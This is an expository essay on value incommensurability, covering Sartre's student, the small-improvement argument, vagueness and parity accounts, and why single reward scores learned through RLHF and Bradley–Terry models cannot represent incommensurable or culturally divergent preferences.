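# Value Incommensurability and the Machine Learning of Human Preferences Across Cultures

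## Preferences, utility functions and learned rewards

In philosophy, two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The idea is relevant to machine learning because developers train language models on records of people's choices, and the usual method turns those records into one number per option.

Sartre (1946) gave a classic example in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, a lecture he delivered in Paris in October 1945. One of his pupils had lost his elder brother in the German offensive of 1940 and wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French in England. But the pupil's mother lived alone with him, his father was something of a collaborator, and he knew that she lived only for him. Sartre found no doctrine that could settle the choice. Under Christian doctrine the pupil should love his neighbour, but both his mother and the fighters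 were his neighbours. Under Kant's ethics he should not treat people merely as means, but he risked doing that to the fighters if he stayed and to his mother if he left. Sartre told him that he was free and so had to choose.

In the original story, the student also lacked information. Caring for his mother was sure to help her, while the journey to England might have ended in a Spanish camp or a desk job. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, removes that uncertainty by giving the student well-informed estimates of what he could contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be. The student still finds neither option better. According to Wang, most philosophers in the field attribute the difficulty to the values themselves, though a minority think missing knowledge always explains it.

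Suppose that a machine has to score both options. A higher score for staying or for leaving ranks that option above the other, and a tie makes them equal. None of these results matches what the student thinks after going through all the facts, so it is unclear what the scores would measure.

### Values, options and preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes abstract values, such as liberty or equality, from the things that have value because of them, such as a career or a sunset. Options are the things of this second kind that a person can choose, which include a career but not a sunset. The student's two options involved at least two values, devotion to one person and loyalty to a whole community.

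The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". It belongs to a person, unlike the claim that X is better than Y. In economics, a preference also takes into account everything that matters to the person. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, gives the example of someone who wants an evening out but stays at home because she promised to babysit. In the economist's sense, she prefers to stay at home. Context can matter to people too, so options have to be described fully. In the chapter's other example, hardly anyone prefers beer to coffee in all circumstances, but people prefer coffee with their breakfast cereal and beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn.

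*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out, however, that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour, and that none of these meanings includes the person's reasons.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On that definition, if the student boards a boat for England, he preferred to fight. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* objects that choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, and nobody would conclude that he preferred death to eloping with her. The definition also leaves no room for a person who neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, since people always end up doing something, even if it is only refusing to choose.

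Sartre's pupil planned to follow whichever feeling turned out to be stronger, but Sartre answered that only staying with his mother could settle how strong his love for her was. If Sartre is right, the pupil's preference did not exist until he chose, so an observer would be wrong to treat the choice as evidence of a preference he already had.

### Utility functions

Decision theorists usually start by assuming that preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, such as tea and coffee, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means, for example, that someone who prefers cherries to blueberries, and blueberries to strawberries, also prefers cherries to strawberries.

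Completeness and transitivity are both disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), completeness is fairly compelling when the options are similar, as investment portfolios are, but much less so when they are of different kinds, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Transitivity has firmer support, because a person who preferred x to y, y to z and z to x would pay a small fee for each of three swaps and end up with what she started with, minus the fees. Transitivity is harder to defend for indifference. If the first of a thousand cups of coffee has no sugar and each later cup has one grain more than the one before, a drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between them, yet much prefer the first cup to the thousandth.

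A utility function assigns one number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for options between which the person is indifferent. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains the construction with a sheet of lined paper. Jill writes the foods she prefers on higher lines and puts two foods on the same line if she is indifferent between them. Every food has a line because her preferences are complete, and only one line because they are transitive. She then labels the lines with any numbers that increase towards the top. For a finite set of options, such a numbering exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

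Jill's numbers are ordinal, which means they show only the order of her preferences. Assigning 300 to bread, 2 to banana and 1 to apple would represent her ranking just as well as 3, 2 and 1. The numbers also do not measure pleasure. Earlier economists explained choices by the quantity of pleasure each option gave, until Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure it accurately and that economists should keep to rankings.

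Averages of ordinal numbers are unreliable because the numbers show only the order of outcomes. Suppose one gamble offers even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

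A cardinal utility function also represents how much better one option is than another. People may have a ranking without this information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people may find oatmeal clearly better than cereal for breakfast but be unable to say how much better. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure these differences. Suppose someone would most like a holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at three in four, and Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5,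 Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

Two people can give identical answers to every such question, with both putting Bangkok at 0.75, and still feel differently about the cities. One may find Cardiff wonderful and Amsterdam terrible, while the other thinks all three places rather bad. Saying that the step from Bangkok to Cardiff matters more to one person than to the other is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement on a scale that both people share. According to the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, utility functions do not justify such comparisons without further assumptions.

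### Rewards learned from comparisons

Developers of language models ask people to compare answers rather than lotteries, because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good. The best-known method for using these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides into fitting a numerical reward to human judgements and then adjusting the language model to make preferred answers more probable.

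Tan and colleagues mention the choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose a user puts this choice to a chatbot, and the model drafts two replies, one advising her to stay and the other to go. An annotator marks which one she prefers. The record of this comparison holds the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. When annotators rank several replies at once, developers often split the ranking into pairs. Judgements can also come from expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checks of whether a task succeeded, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

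From many such records the developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score, r. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If reply a scores 2 and reply b scores 1, then r(b) − r(a) is −1, and the chance that the annotator picks a is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore warns that a reward model is a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

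Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the penalty for each record as log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))). The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen reply one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen reply one point below.

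The fitted gap therefore reflects how reliably people pick one reply over another, not how much better they think it is. If every annotator picked one reply because it was slightly clearer, the gap would be very large. The distances between the fitted numbers are meaningful, but they come from how often people choose each reply.

The formula also makes the assumptions of utility theory. Of any two scores, one is higher or they are equal, and if a scores higher than b and b higher than c, then a scores higher than c. If annotators choose a over b 73% of the time and b over c 73% of the time, each gap in score is 1, so the gap between a and c is 2. The formula then predicts that annotators will choose a over c 88% of the time, regardless of how they actually choose between the two. A reward model can only approximate choices that break this pattern, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction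 & Uncertainty* (2026) accordingly describes RLHF as limited to transitive preferences that a single score can express.

In the last stage, the developers train the language model to produce replies with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favors higher scores. If only two replies are possible, and they start out equally likely but score one point apart, the trained model produces the higher-scoring one 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the scores can grow in the finished model.

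Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. This method still relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the method by substituting an implied reward into that formula.

The discussion so far has assumed one annotator, but in practice many people supply the comparisons, possibly from several countries. The standard method pools their choices into one score per reply, without recording who made each comparison. Halpern and colleagues observe that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and conflicts between them as noise around a shared truth. That works well enough for tasks on which people largely agree. On many other matters, opinions about the right reply differ across backgrounds and cultures, and pooling them amounts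 to a vote under an unstated rule.

In an invented version of the emigration question, half of the annotators live in a country where 96% favour the advice to stay, and half live in a country where opinion splits evenly. The pooled share is 73%, so the best-fitting score gap for this pair is about 1. The gap would be the same if all the annotators came from one country and each favoured staying 73% of the time. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether the countries differed or each annotator was uncertain.

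A single learned score therefore raises the questions of whether one person's values, such as the student's love for his mother and his wish to fight, fit on one scale, and whether the values of several cultures do. Answering yes to the first question would not settle the second, because two people can each have a complete ranking of their options and still lack a common unit for comparing what is at stake for them.

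## What it means for options to be incommensurable

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but no ratio of whole numbers expresses how much longer. Writers on value have kept the idea of a missing common measure, but they mean different things by it.

### The meanings of the word

Some philosophers, including Ruth Chang, stay close to the word's geometric meaning and call two things incommensurable when no cardinal scale measures both. One of the two may still be better. Oatmeal and cereal are incommensurable in this sense for someone who prefers oatmeal but can't say by how much. A reward model could match that ranking just by giving oatmeal the higher score.

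Joseph Raz gave the word a stronger meaning in 1986, under which two options lack even an ordinal ranking because neither is better and they are not equally good. The encyclopedia's 2021 revision recommended the geometric sense, but its more recent text follows Raz. His sense is the one that poses a problem for a learned score. Reiff (2013) argues in *Incommensurability and moral value* that the two senses coincide, because values without a common scale cannot be compared either.

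James Griffin used the word "incommensurable" more loosely. He included trumping, where even the smallest amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. If a hospital puts lives before money in this way, its managers can always tell which of two budgets is better, because they pick the one that saves more lives and compare costs only to break ties. Griffin also described a weaker pattern, discontinuity, where enough of one value outranks any amount of the other. In both patterns, the options can still be fully ranked.

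Other comparisons fail because the question makes no sense. The number four is neither tastier than the colour blue, nor less tasty, nor equally tasty, because numbers and colours have no taste. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable. Nobody has to make choices that depend on such comparisons, so philosophers mostly leave them aside.

"Incomparable" is the least consistently used of these terms. Raz treats it as a synonym of "incommensurable", while Chang and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserve it for options between which no positive value relation holds. A positive relation, such as "better than", specifies how two things compare, whereas "not better than" specifies only how they do not. In this second sense, all incommensurable options are incomparable if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only positive relations, but some are comparable if there is a fourth. Andersson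 and Herlitz warn in *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 essay collection, that authors use different terms for the same phenomenon and the same term for different phenomena.

### Values, options and the respect of comparison

Much of the modern debate goes back to Isaiah Berlin, who held that there are several basic values and that they can clash without a common measure. But options that serve different values are not necessarily incommensurable. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) compare Einstein with Salieri, the mediocre composer in the film *Amadeus*. Einstein was clearly the greater genius, even though physics and music are very different fields. Similarly, a job that is both better paid and more interesting than another is better in those two respects taken together, however one weighs pay against interest.

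Two values may have no general rate of exchange even though each particular conflict between them has an answer. The philosopher Henry Richardson calls this weak commensurability. Even when only one value matters, it may be impossible to rank the options. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and Chang points out that two pleasures could then be incomparable.

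Regret is also weak evidence that options are incommensurable. A person who clearly prefers vanilla may choose two scoops of it over one scoop of chocolate and still feel that she has missed something no amount of vanilla can replace. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. The choice is terrible, but the two outcomes may be equally bad, and if they are, they are commensurable.

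Whether two options are incommensurable also depends on the respect in which they are compared, which Chang calls the covering consideration. The claim "Paris is better than Slough" is incomplete until it is clear what Paris is better for, such as a romantic weekend. Two careers may be incommensurable as sources of purpose even though one clearly offers more financial stability. The user who asked a chatbot whether to emigrate can rank her options by freedom and by security, and has difficulty only when she asks which is better overall. An annotator who marks one of the chatbot's replies as "better" without being told in what respect has to choose a respect herself, and the record does not show which one she used.

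Raz thought that some goods depend on a refusal to compare. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz argued that believing companionship and money to be incommensurable is part of being capable of such a relationship. He did not rank companionship above money, because anyone who took the money would then be acting against reason. Chang objects that, on Raz's account, incommensurability would depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. This is a problem for Raz if he wants an account of value that holds for everyone, but it does not affect his more modest observation that a person can turn the money down without having ranked anything.

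### The small-improvement argument

Examples like the student's choice between his mother and the war suggest that incommensurable options exist, but an example leaves open that the options are simply equal. Raz had a way of ruling this out. He imagined a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and then improved the legal career slightly, for instance by raising the salary. Chang later named the reasoning the small-improvement argument:

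1. The legal career is not better than the musical career, and the musical career is not better than the legal one.
2. The better-paid legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is not better than the musical career.
4. So the original legal career and the musical career are not equally good either.

Anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other, just as anything heavier than one of two equally heavy bags is heavier than the other. So if the two original careers were equally good, the better-paid legal career would be better than both. But by the third premise, it is not better than the musical career, so the original careers are not equally good. The first premise already rules out "better" and "worse", so none of the three usual relations holds.

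The argument also shows how incommensurability differs from indifference. When someone is indifferent between two options, even a small bonus to one should make them prefer it. The person in this example notices the bonus, since she judges the better-paid legal career better than the original one, but she still does not find it better than the musical career. Disagreement cannot explain the result either, since only one person is judging.

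Economists and decision theorists noticed the same pattern in preferences long before Raz did. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

The argument proves nothing unless its premises are true of some real pair of options. Andersson and Herlitz suggest a week in Iceland and a week in Seoul as an example. A slightly better meal on the flight to Reykjavik improves the Iceland trip but would hardly settle the choice. Premises 1 and 3 are the weak points because they deny that one option is better, when the chooser may only be entitled to say that she cannot find it better, or that it is not clearly better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) criticises the argument on these grounds, saying that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy in the meaning of "better".

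A large improvement does settle the comparison. If the legal career came with ten times the salary and half the hours, most people would find it better than the musical one, and if it came with a miserable salary and no free evenings, they would find it worse. A satisfactory explanation has to cover both of these cases and the wide range between them, where improvements to the legal career seem to make no difference.

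### Ignorance of a hidden ranking

One explanation is that the careers do have a ranking but the chooser does not know it. Forrester (2022) defends a view of this kind in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, arguing that all options are comparable and that some only look incommensurable because the relevant knowledge is difficult or even impossible to get.

Some of this ignorance is about ordinary facts, such as how often orchestras hire clarinettists, and learning them may settle the choice. But people still hesitate after learning such facts, as Wang's well-informed version of Sartre's student did. A defender of a hidden ranking therefore needs a ranking that stays hidden even from well-informed choosers. Epistemicism, a theory of vague words, offers a model. On this theory, a man is bald if he has fewer than some exact number of hairs, although nobody can ever discover that number. Flanigan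 and Halstead argue that, if epistemicism is true, the options in small-improvement cases are comparable, because "better" also has an exact but unknowable boundary.

It is hard to say what the missing fact would be. Someone who has spent a week in Iceland and a week in Seoul knows how much she enjoyed each, and neither a friend nor an expert could tell her which was better for her. The defender can answer that people sometimes misjudge their own evaluations, particularly when two options are close. That is plausible for a single close pair, but less so for the long middle stretch of legal careers, because the best and the worst of them are far apart and the chooser can easily rank them against each other. She would have to know how these careers compare among themselves but not how any of them compares with the musical career.

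### Vagueness in "better"

John Broome, the most prominent defender of the vagueness account, attributes the difficulty to vagueness in the comparison itself. Vague words have borderline cases: some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting their hairs does not settle the matter. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome compares a reddish orange with a series of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange, and bluish purple definitely is not, but some colours in between are neither definitely redder nor definitely not redder.

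He treats Sartre's student in the same way, holding the option of staying at home fixed and varying the option of leaving. Leaving is definitely better if the student can reach England easily and is likely to do a great deal for the liberation of France. Staying is definitely better if the journey is very dangerous and will probably fail. For some journeys between these extremes, neither option is definitely better.

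Broome makes this precise with a theory of vagueness called supervaluation. A vague word has many admissible precise meanings, called sharpenings, and a sentence is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. On each sharpening of "better", leaving is better than staying, or worse, or equally good. So it is definitely true that one of the three relations holds, but not definite which. This undermines the small-improvement argument, because its first and third premises are no longer definitely true.

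Some options might also definitely stand in none of the three relations, a possibility Broome calls hard incommensurateness. He once thought he could refute it with what he called the collapsing principle. Suppose that the musical career is definitely not better than a certain legal career, but it is unsettled whether the legal career is better than the musical one. The principle implies that the legal career is definitely better, since there is some case for calling it better and none for calling the musical career better.

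If there were a middle zone of legal careers that were definitely neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the musical career, its edges would be blurred, because "better" is vague. At the upper edge would be legal careers for which it is unsettled whether they are better than the musical career, although the musical career is definitely not better than they are. By the collapsing principle, these legal careers would be definitely better, so the matter would not be unsettled after all. The edge therefore could not be blurred, and Broome concluded that no such zone exists.

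Luke Elson's counterexample to the collapsing principle involves holidays. Elson wants to visit a large country, and he does not care how large it is as long as it counts as large. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination for him than France, but it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland. Since Elson finds all countries that are not large equally good, France must then be definitely large. But by the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, so France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

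Erik Carlson and Johan Gustafsson have published other counterexamples, although Gustafsson does not accept Elson's. Broome considers theirs less watertight but still effective, and he now concedes that the principle is not true in every case, though he thinks it may well hold in common ones. Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, pointed out that a weaker version survives Elson's example. This version implies only that the legal career is definitely either better than the musical career or equally good. It would also exclude hard incommensurateness, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it.

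His other argument does not depend on the principle. As the journey to England gets safer, leaving seems to get steadily closer to being better than staying. Vagueness explains this, because leaving is better than staying on more and more of the sharpenings. In a zone of hard incommensurateness, all the journeys would compare with staying in exactly the same way, although some of them are clearly better than others. Broome admits that other assumptions could account for the gradual change, so he considers this evidence inconclusive. Elson and Andersson also appeal to simplicity. Everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague, so if vagueness can explain the hard cases, we have no reason to add anything more mysterious.

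Chang objects to treating incommensurability as vagueness because people can settle vague cases by decree. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, one may stipulate that he is, and no question remains. But someone who stipulates that investment banking is a better career than interior design has learned nothing about either career, and Chang insists that how they compare is still an open question. Defenders of the vagueness view have attributed this sense of an open question to the anxiety that surrounds important decisions. Chang replies with the example of a schoolteacher who has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the answer, but a decree still leaves the question open.

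The finger painting example rebuts the appeal to anxiety, but the objection depends on an intuition that not everyone shares. The objection works best against the idea that hard choices are only about how to use a word. A defender of vagueness can accept that the choice is about more than a word and still hold that the comparison has no definite result.

### Rough equality and parity

Griffin and Derek Parfit thought that comparisons between very different things are rough by nature. Parfit imagined a novelist and two poets competing for a literary prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but not necessarily better than the Novelist. The First Poet and the Novelist are then roughly equal. Rough equality does not mean that the difference between them is small or that it hardly matters who wins.

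Rough equality, unlike exact equality, is not transitive. The Novelist may be roughly equal to both poets even though the poets are not roughly equal to each other. Parfit later called the phenomenon imprecision and denied that it came from vague concepts or ignorance. He thought it was "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

The meaning of rough equality is less clear. It may be a loose form of ordinary equality or something new. Chang interprets it as the claim that one writer is better although nobody can say by how much, which is hardly what Parfit meant. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) object in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* that Parfit's notion lacks structure. It allows for the results of the small-improvement argument but does little to explain them.

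Chang argues for a fourth relation, parity. Two options are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her main example in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) compares Mozart and Michelangelo as creative artists. Each is more creative in some respects, but neither seems more creative overall. It would also be odd to call them equally creative, since they worked in such different arts. This could still be a case of incomparability, so Chang needs a further argument to show that the two are comparable.

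In her chaining argument, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone talentless. Mozart is more creative than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang then relies on the principle that, between two very different things, a small change in one respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability. If Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, he is therefore comparable with each earlier one, all the way back to Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, a fourth relation must hold between them.

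The argument looks like the paradox of the heap, or sorites. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so repeating the step seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Elson's *Heaps and Chains* (2014) examines whether the chaining argument is a sorites of this kind. In Chang's own series, Mozart is more creative than the last sculptor but not more creative than Michelangelo, so at some point a step no larger than the others ends his superiority. If a small step can end superiority, it is not obvious why one could not also end comparability. Chang can answer that losing superiority only replaces one comparison with another, whereas losing comparability leaves no comparison at all. But someone who believes in incomparability will see no reason to accept that losing comparability needs a larger step, and may object that Chang's principle assumes what she set out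 to prove.

Parity is also difficult to define in positive terms. Chang says that the difference between two things on a par has a size but favours neither. Carlson tries to avoid adding a new basic relation by defining parity in terms of the usual three. Chang remains the most ambitious defender of comparability, having already argued in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997) that no two bearers of value are ever incomparable.

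### Several permissible rankings

Wlodek Rabinowicz starts from preferences rather than new relations between options. In his account, one option is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. The clarinettist and the lawyer can thus choose differently without either making a mistake. Once he allows that people may also lack a preference altogether, his scheme has room for fifteen relations between two options, though he does not claim that all occur.

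Hájek and Rabinowicz connect this to the weighing of criteria. A career has several good features, and there is usually no single correct weight for each of them. Each admissible set of weights produces a ranking of the options. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in all of these rankings, and the two are equally good if they tie in all of them. If the rankings disagree, the options are incommensurable.

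Suppose the legal career scores 8 for security and 4 for artistic satisfaction, while the musical career scores 4 and 8. A raise lifts the legal career's security score to 8.2. Suppose also that any weight on security from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable, with the remaining weight on artistic satisfaction.

| Weight on security | Legal career | Better-paid legal career | Musical career |
|---|---|---|---|
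| 0.3 | 5.20 | 5.26 | 6.80 |
| 0.4 | 5.60 | 5.68 | 6.40 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.10 | 6.00 |
| 0.6 | 6.40 | 6.52 | 5.60 |
| 0.7 | 6.80 | 6.94 | 5.20 |

The legal career beats the musical one in two rows, loses in two and ties in one, so neither is better and they are not equally good. The raise improves the legal career in every row, but the better-paid version still loses to the musical career in the first two rows, so it is not better than the musical career. All the premises of the small-improvement argument are therefore true. A larger raise that took security to 14 would make the legal career better than the musical one, because it would then be ahead in all five rows.

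Incommensurability also comes in degrees on this account. The better-paid legal career ranks above the musical one in two of the three different orderings in the table. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" if it ranks higher in nearly all permissible orderings. In their example, Einstein and Bach are plausibly incommensurable as geniuses. Ranking Einstein above Chopin is perhaps a little easier, ranking him above Schumann is easier still, and he is simply a greater genius than Salieri.

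Unlike "better", "almost better" can form a cycle. For example, a hundred options can be ranked in a hundred ways by starting with one ranking and repeatedly moving the top option to the bottom. Each option in the original ranking is above the next in 99 of the hundred rankings, and the last is above the first in 99 of them too. Someone who mistook "almost better" for "better" would conclude that each option is better than the next and that the last is better than the first.

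The account has to explain which rankings are permissible, but it gives no method for identifying them. Whether a weight of 0.2 on security is reasonable is itself a question about value. The degrees also depend on the method of counting, since the better-paid legal career leads in two of three orderings but in three of five rows. In population ethics, Hájek and Rabinowicz want to avoid the conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson regard the degrees as an advance on Parfit, but they argue that the account can avoid this conclusion only with major drawbacks.

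Formally, permissible rankings closely resemble Broome's sharpenings, because in both cases one option is better, or definitely better, only if it ranks higher on all of them. But the two accounts differ on the clarinettist. If "better" is vague, it is indefinite whether she is choosing the worse career, whereas if several rankings are permissible, she definitely is not, and neither is the person who prefers the law. Gustafsson doubts whether Rabinowicz can keep to ordinary preferences. He argues that if Chang's case for a fourth relation between values works, it works just as well for a fourth relation between preferences.

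### Whether comparatives allow gaps

The accounts of Raz, Chang and Rabinowicz all assume that "better" can leave two options unranked. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, deny that any comparative in natural language can do this. According to their principle of Comparability, if two things can both be assessed for some quality, one of them has it at least as much as the other. One of "better", "worse" and "equally good" must therefore apply to the two careers. In their terms, even Chang believes in incomparability, because she thinks none of the three applies to Mozart and Michelangelo.

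The principle belongs to a family of rules that speakers follow whatever the subject is. Someone who hears that John is "glofer" than Mary and that Mary is "glofer" than Fred can conclude that John is "glofer" than Fred, without knowing what "glof" means. Dorr and his co-authors think that Comparability is also part of the logic of comparatives. They allow for apparent exceptions where a word changes its meaning. A seminar is neither longer nor shorter than Fifth Avenue, but only because "long" refers to time for a seminar and to distance for a street.

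Some of Dorr and colleagues' arguments use a principle called Strong Monotonicity: if x is good and y is not good, then x is better than y. Though it sounds like a truism, it implies that if two careers are incommensurable, either both are good or neither is. If the musical career were just good enough to count as good and the legal career just fell short, the musical career would be better, so the two would not be incommensurable. Believers in incommensurability can instead accept a weaker rule, which Dorr and colleagues also accept, that anything at least as good as a good thing is itself good. This rule implies Strong Monotonicity only if one already accepts Comparability. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defend the possibility of incomparable values.

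Comparability has other consequences that are hard to accept. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw out some of them and concede that opponents may treat them as additional reasons to reject the principle. Even if Comparability is true, it does not show which of the two careers is better, so its defenders still have to explain the hesitation. They can appeal to either ignorance or vagueness.

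### What a learner would have to do

These accounts have different implications for a system that learns from people's choices. If hard choices are due to ignorance, a complete ranking exists, and the system should collect more facts about the options and more careful judgements. It could then acceptably aim for a single score per option, with a margin of error that shrinks as the evidence improves. If the ranking is unknowable even in principle, some of that uncertainty will always remain. Defenders of comparability can accept this approach if they attribute hard choices to ignorance rather than vagueness.

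If "better" is vague, more data will not produce a sharp boundary. The system would have to represent a blurred one, for instance by recording how definitely one option is better than another and treating the cases in the middle as having no hidden answer. Vagueness differs from ordinary uncertainty because it can remain even when the facts are known, as when someone knows exactly how many hairs a man has but still can't say whether he is bald.

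If Chang is right, the system needs a fourth label for options on a par, separate from a tie and from "unknown". Chang has made proposals for AI design along these lines. *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a mathematical proof that intervals cannot represent parity, which would rule out giving each option a range of values and treating overlapping ranges as parity. Rough equality would also need its own label. If A is roughly equal to B and B to C, the system could not infer that A is roughly equal to C, as it could with ties.

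If several rankings are permissible, the system can keep all of them and place one option above another only when they all agree. This is the idea behind multi-utility representations in decision theory. The designers would still have to decide which rankings to admit. They could not just infer them from annotators' choices, because people may hold rankings that nobody ought to hold, and a group with uniform habits may leave out reasonable ones.

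One choice between the law and the clarinet would not show which of these accounts is correct. The designers can rule out indifference by repeating the choice with a slightly better legal career, and ordinary ignorance by informing the chooser about both careers first. If she still finds neither career better, the ranking may be unknowable or vague, the careers may be on a par, or several rankings may be permissible, and more answers of the same kind would not show which of these is true.

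## Why one utility function cannot represent incommensurable options

No utility function can match the preferences of the person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinetist. Her options are law, music and improved law, which is the legal job with a raise. Suppose some utility function u matched her preferences, assigning one option a higher number than another exactly when she prefers it.

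1. She prefers neither law nor music to the other, so neither u(law) nor u(music) is the higher number.
2. Of any two numbers, one is higher or they are equal, so u(law) = u(music).
3. She prefers improved law to law, so u(improved law) > u(law).
4. Then u(improved law) > u(music), so she must prefer improved law to music. But she does not.

The second step is a problem because equal numbers normally mean indifference. A designer could define a tie to mean "no ranking" instead, but a small raise would still break the tie, and the function would rank law with the raise above music.

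Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an observer can infer little from a choice between options that are on a par. If apple pie and lemon sorbet are on a par for Alice and she picks the pie, it does not follow that she finds the pie at least as tasty as the sorbet, or that she would always choose the pie if it came with whipped cream.

The proof needs only three options and holds regardless of where the numbers come from. A larger reward model would not help, because it would still return one number per reply.

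Adding a margin of error does not let a single score represent these preferences either. Suppose the designer treats two options as unranked when their scores differ by at most 1, and music scores 6. Every legal career that the chooser cannot rank against music must then score between 5 and 7. She can rank the legal careers against each other, so each raise she notices must lift the score by more than 1. Only one such raise fits between 5 and 7, so the score cannot represent the long middle range of legal careers, where several successive raises fail to settle the choice.

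### One function that adds rankings

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who do not rank every pair of options. He kept a single utility function, which gives x a higher number than y if a person prefers x, and gives them equal numbers if she is indifferent. The reverse does not hold, since x can also get the higher number when she does not rank the two.

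Suppose law scores 10 for money and 2 for art, music scores 2 and 10, and improved law scores 11 and 2. With equal weights on money and art, law and music both average 6 and improved law averages 6.5. This function matches the chooser's only preference, which is for improved law over law. But it also ranks improved law above music, and she does not. The gap is 0.5 in both cases, so nobody could tell from the numbers which ranking is hers.

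Other weights also work. With a weight of 0.6 on money, law gets 6.8, improved law 7.4 and music 5.2, so music comes last. With a weight of 0.4, music comes first. All of these functions meet Aumann's condition for the three careers, but the rankings they add contradict each other. Music's rank depends on which function the analyst picked, not on anything the chooser thinks.

### Sets of utility functions

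The analyst can keep several of these functions and rank two options only when all of them agree. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* that some set of utility functions represents a person's preferences over lotteries in this way if those preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility apart from completeness. The theorem covers any finite list of prizes and many infinite ones.

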